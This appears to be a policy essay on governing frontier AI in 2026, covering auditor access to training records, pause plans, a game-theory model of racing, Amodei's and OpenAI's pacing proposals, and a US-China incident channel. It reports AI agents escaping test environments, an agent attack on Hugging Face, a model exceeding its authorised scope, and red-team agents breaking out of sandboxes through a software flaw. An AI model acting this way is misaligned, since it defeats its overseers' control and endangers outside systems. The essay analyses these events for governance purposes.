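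Rules can also go out of date. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill writes few technical standards into law and instead licenses verifiers to judge each company's framework. Fathom (2026) adds that verifiers could improve their methods as they compete, and that the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed. Fathom is hardly neutral, having promoted the model for years, but this is a good answer for test methods. It doesn't cover everything, such as the bill's one-way computing threshold. Competition could also reward the most lenient verifier. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

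A harder version of the objection is that there is not yet enough science to put into law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) makes this point about OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework. The blueprint calls for severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, but these depend on methods that do not exist yet. The objection is partly right, and it is a reason to introduce duties in stages. Evaluators cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden goals, but they can check whether a company followed its own policy or left out bad test results. A law could require those checks now and add others as they become reliable. It should give auditors a right to see records from the start, because they need those records to develop better methods.

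The objection with the most political force concerns China. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) reports critics' warnings that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness. Amodei, who wants regulation, also writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. How much regulation slows development depends heavily on the rule. At a doubling every four months, a 30-day review before release delays customers' access by about a quarter of a doubling, and it need not delay research at all. An audit that runs alongside normal work causes even less delay. An order to suspend training could cause far more, which is why the FRONTIER Act reserves it for emergencies.

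American rules can also cover Chinese models sold in the United States, as Hassabis proposes. Chinese developers already face government checks before they offer chatbots to the public, although these focus on political content. Some safety duties also help an American company keep its lead. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require large developers to explain how they protect their model weights, and a competitor would gain more from a stolen model than from a month's delay. These points don't answer the objection to a long pause by one country alone.

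### A worked case: the auditor who cannot see the training records

Suppose a signatory of the Accord hires an auditor in December 2026 to check its claim that training did not reward deception. The auditor asks for the training records, and the company refuses to share them because they contain trade secrets. Without the records, the auditor cannot confirm or refute the claim.

The company has met its milestone under the Accord because it hired an auditor. The auditor can tell the board committee that it could not reach a conclusion, and the committee can order managers to hand over the records but doesn't have to. The auditor's contract determines whether the public hears about the refusal. The FTC or a state attorney general could sue the company for deception if it later advertises a successful audit, but it would probably face no consequences if it said nothing.

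Under self-regulation, the consequences of refusing to give an auditor records depend on whether membership is compulsory. A brokerage that refuses to give FINRA its records faces suspension and eventually expulsion, which bars it from doing business with the public. An AI body could copy that rule, but Hassabis's outline doesn't include it, and in the voluntary stage a developer could refuse and keep selling. Even with compulsory membership, expelling a company whose models run in thousands of businesses would hurt its customers so badly that the threat might not be credible. The body would do better to withhold approval of the company's next model until the auditor had seen the records.

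The EU's AI Act gives the company's auditor no general right to the records, but the AI Office can demand relevant information and fine the company if it refuses. That works if the model is on sale in Europe and the Office knows what to ask for. An auditor who could tell the Office that the company had refused to hand over records would help the Office know what to ask for. In Illinois, the duty to be audited would not yet apply.

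The FRONTIER Act deals with the case most directly. A very large developer would have to give its verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems on request, so far as "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. The developer could impose security measures narrowly tailored to protect its secrets, such as confidentiality agreements, but could not use them as a reason to withhold necessary evidence. The verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report and could refer any refusal of access to the Attorney General.

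The fine alone would not settle the matter, because ninety days of refusal would cost up to $90 million, less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. A court order would be much harder to ignore, since judges can punish defiance. The company's best remaining argument would be that training records are not "reasonably necessary", and a court could take months to rule on that. The Commerce Department could prevent the dispute by naming training records, checkpoints and reward data in its rules before the first verifier asks for them.

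## Deciding in advance when to slow down together

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but the Secretary would still have to recognise when to do so. Developers face the same problem, and they also have to worry that competitors will carry on. Such questions are easier to settle in advance than in a crisis, when facts are scarce and a launch may be days away.

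A usable plan has five parts:

1. A threshold. This is a measurement or event that starts the process, worded so that two people with the same facts would agree whether it had happened.
2. A named decision-maker, with a deputy and a deadline, to whom staff must report warning signs like those at OpenAI in May 2026.
3. A prepared response that lists what stops and what continues. Halting training does little if agents built on the last checkpoint keep working across the company.
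4. A way for others to verify the response, since competitors will not hold back for long on trust.
5. A condition for resuming. Without one, a pause ends when the commercial pressure becomes strong enough.

By early December 2026 no group of developers had publicly signed a plan with all five parts.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Company safety frameworks contain the first part and some of the third. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had also promised to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready, but version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor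 reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version relies on regular risk reports and published plans for improving safety.

A reasonable argument for the change is that if the most careful company stops and the others do not, less careful companies will soon have the most advanced models. But the new condition may seldom apply. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site hostile to his proposals. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. The old promise was not very secure either, because the company could and did rewrite it.

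### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped work in 2026, mostly for reasons their frameworks had not specified. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. A second escape in September led to a broader pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Between the two restarts, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

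Amodei said that Anthropic's delay in November, by contrast, was not caused by any incident, and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller research projects continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

| What stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for resuming |
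|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Stronger safeguards, as judged by OpenAI |
| OpenAI's training, testing and tool use with its most capable models (September) | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI's confidence in its new safeguards |
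| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | None announced |
| First stage of training Anthropic's next model (November) | None; a precaution | At least six weeks, until January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress on safety and security |
| General release of some advanced Anthropic models (November) | The models fell short of Anthropic's standards | No end date | Better detection of misuse, as judged by Anthropic |

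OpenAI used the September pause to test its restricted environments. It had teams of agents try to break out, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One of the flaws they exploited was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on. OpenAI fixed what the agents had found, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and reported that no route to the internet had been both trivial to exploit and invisible to its monitors.

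The public has only OpenAI's word for most of this. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the announcement to 23 October, 22 days after training had restarted. A competitor that had paused in solidarity would have stayed paused for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs to separate flaws they had found in its internal monitoring.

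### Why a developer might race anyway

OpenAI complained of the opposite problem. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that the September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals meet comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The table below illustrates it with invented payoffs for two developers, A and B. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

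| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose the two sign an agreement to hold back. A breach comes to light with probability p and costs the developer L. Breaking the agreement while the other side keeps it is worth 4 − pL on average, and keeping it is worth 3. Holding back therefore pays when

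pL ≥ 1

If L is 4, the chance of detection has to reach 25%. If L is 10, 10% is enough, and if L is below 1, even certain detection will not deter anyone. A contract or law could impose the penalty. Without either, the main punishment is that the other side starts racing too. If it does so at once, a detected cheat gets 1 instead of 4, so L is 3 and the chance of detection has to reach one in three. Slow detection weakens this punishment because the cheat keeps its lead for longer, which is why the 22 days of silence matter.

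The example leaves out a lot. An agreement among more developers has more ways to fail. If five developers each have an independent 90% chance of keeping the agreement, the chance that all five do is only 59%.

Developers also start from unequal positions. A company that is behind may gain little from a joint slowdown that preserves the leader's advantage. If holding back together is worth only 1.5 to it, and racing alone is still worth 4, pL has to reach 2.5. At L = 4, that requires detecting 63% of breaches.

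Nobody knows the true payoffs either, because they depend on how dangerous the next model is. A developer that thinks the danger is remote will put a higher value on racing than one that expects to lose control of its agents.

That second developer may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing alone is worth only 2, because an uncontrolled model would harm the company that built it. Each developer then does best by holding back as long as the other does, even without the threat of a penalty. The danger is that they won't trust each other to hold back. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if a developer thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. In that case, prompt and credible information about what competitors are doing would help more than a fine.

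### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatories at launch, including chief executives and chief scientists, and the number later passed 1,300. Thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

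The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to the letter, industry, government and society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). So many people probably signed because the request was modest. People can want these tools whether they expect a slowdown to be necessary next year or never. But the letter did not specify a threshold for slowing down or who would decide, so the signatories' agreement might not survive an actual decision to slow down.

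### What Amodei proposes

Amodei (2026) went further in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI's capabilities. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, though this is an informed guess.

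Amodei also explained that he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control, so the extra time would have been of little use. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who would make any later promise easier to verify. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

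He hopes to gain much more time than companies have given up so far. Gaining a year would take nearly nine delays as long as Anthropic's, and every close competitor would have to match each one.

Amodei's sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), turns the plan into five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI builds its successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Under the last principle, regulators could block the training or release of a model that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

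The speed limit is the most original of these. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to develop the next one. Anthropic is trying this with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, and Amodei wants a law to require 60 to 90 days at first. If a company trained such a model every four months, a 14-day wait would leave it about three and a half months to use each model to develop the next, while a 90-day wait would leave it one month. The company could still use older models during the wait, so progress would slow rather than stop. A company might avoid the rule by dividing one large advance into several that are each too small to count, so the law would have to measure the total improvement since the last wait.

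thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts that they would be enforceable. He expects that a company could satisfy a duty to assess risk with a document written for the regulator while it followed another policy in practice, and points out that Anthropic already keeps a separate framework for California's SB 53. His objection is strongest for risk reports. A waiting period is harder to fake if an embedded evaluator can see which models are doing research.

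### OpenAI's proposed common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed on 22 November that developers agree not to cross common limits until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One example would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Altman backed the idea, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

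The logarithm of perplexity is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when this figure reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. If the logarithms are natural, a model at that level typically gives the right token a probability of about one half.

Companies are hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its models' perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total score of 700. If one company splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their averages per token are 0.70 and 0.54. The second company would seem to have passed the limit long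 ago. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, as long as everyone used the same secret text.

Other problems are harder to fix. Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, but outsiders cannot check them because they come from its internal code.

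Altman and Brockman built on Pachocki's idea in their essay of 30 November. Diario TI reports the objection that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would verify that companies respect it or what would happen to one that did not. Their plan therefore has a type of threshold and the beginnings of a condition for resuming, but no decision-maker and no means of verification. Amodei's outline makes the regulator the decision-maker but leaves the thresholds open. The two plans would fit together fairly well. Amodei welcomed the perplexity measure as a step towards a common scale, so the two sides have at least some agreement to build on.

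### How countries could check each other

An agreement between countries needs more verification than one between companies under the same law, because no court could fine a government that broke it. Inspectors would probably start with computing power. Each side could declare its largest data centres and how many advanced chips they contain, and the other could check this against satellite images, electricity use and records of chip sales. Devices attached to the hardware could then record how much of the computing was used for training.

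These checks could detect a large secret training run. They would be much less useful for limiting the pace of research, because the same chips can switch between serving customers and running experiments within a day, and discovering a better training method may take little computing. Brundage and colleagues put the earliest date for such hardware checks at late 2027, which supports the main request in "Pacing the Frontier", to build the tools before anyone needs them.

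### The case against slowing down

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, although he added that "we have to be careful". He had already rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His administration prefers voluntary commitments, which let the companies set the pace. A serious argument for that position is that if AI can cure diseases, a delay would also lead to deaths. Amodei accepts this himself, and wrote in September that his father had died of a disease that was cured a few years later.

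In September, Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The pauses of 2026 partly support him, because companies stopped without an agreement. But those pauses lasted weeks, and the companies did not know what their competitors were doing. Delaying a launch also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally. Outlook India reports that Musk suggested research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would also leave companies free to use those capabilities internally.

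The fear that China will catch up is harder to answer. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, so one six-week delay could use up an eighth to a quarter of it. He would protect the lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and by cracking down on the theft and copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures make a short American slowdown safer but an agreement with China less likely, because it is difficult to ask a rival for restraint while promising to keep it behind. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

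Many critics distrust the people proposing the rules. Anthropic went public on 19 November, raising $81 billion, and Amodei published his outline for a law 11 days later. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes the common complaint that such rules would protect the current leaders. He adds that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could stop a model. Freedom Bunker, which reports his criticism, also notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's delay therefore seems to have put it at a competitive disadvantage, which is some evidence that the delay was sincere.

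Who bears the burden matters more than motives. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier would fall mainly on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and would give smaller companies time to catch up. The law should address Le Pogam's worry about officials, for example by making emergency orders expire quickly unless a court extends them.

Others think pacing is far too weak. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. thezvi wishes Amodei would say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since his argument about authoritarian states would not apply to it.

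### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed in September to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official accounts, which differ slightly.

| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
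| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names is mostly cosmetic, since "super intelligence" is the term Trump prefers for AI in general. Neither account defines an incident.

Trump and Xi met again in November in Shenzhen. Before the trip, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks should help prevent misunderstandings, spread good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and establish the channel, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards he said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this, so either side could later deny it or interpret it differently.

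In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several experts described what the channel would need. Paul Triolo of DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, a consulting firm, suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is more useful because it would produce a message before anyone was hurt, although it would also produce many more messages, some of them embarrassing.

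Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that requires companies to report serious incidents. A fast line between capitals cannot make up for slow reporting by developers, and the United States had no general federal reporting requirement. News of an American agent's breach of a Chinese hospital might therefore reach Washington as late as OpenAI's notice about Medicare reached Australia.

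Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can manage at present. Even so, a working channel could keep a government from mistaking an attack by a runaway agent for an act of war.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

Government preparation for such a day appears, from the outside, to be mostly at an early stage. In June 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA held a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists from government and industry responded to a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system. It then held a second exercise and, in January 2025, published the *JCDC AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. These plans treat AI mainly as another kind of software that attackers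 may exploit. The guidance on runaway agents that CISA, the NSA and CAISI issued in October 2026 addresses the problem more directly, but it only advises organisations and does not give anyone authority to stop a developer.

RAND's crisis games simulated an AGI emergency, but many of the players were former officials. Governments should rehearse with the people who would make the decisions in a real one.

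The Hugging Face attack would make a good script for an exercise, because it began on a Saturday and neither the victim nor the developer knew at first whose agents were responsible. The exercise could give serving officials and developers' night staff the facts in the order they emerged, and time how long they took to identify the source. It should then test whether the developer can stop every copy of its agents, including those running on other companies' computers, and whether anyone in government can legally order it to. If the participants succeed, they should have to decide what evidence they would need before the agents could run again.
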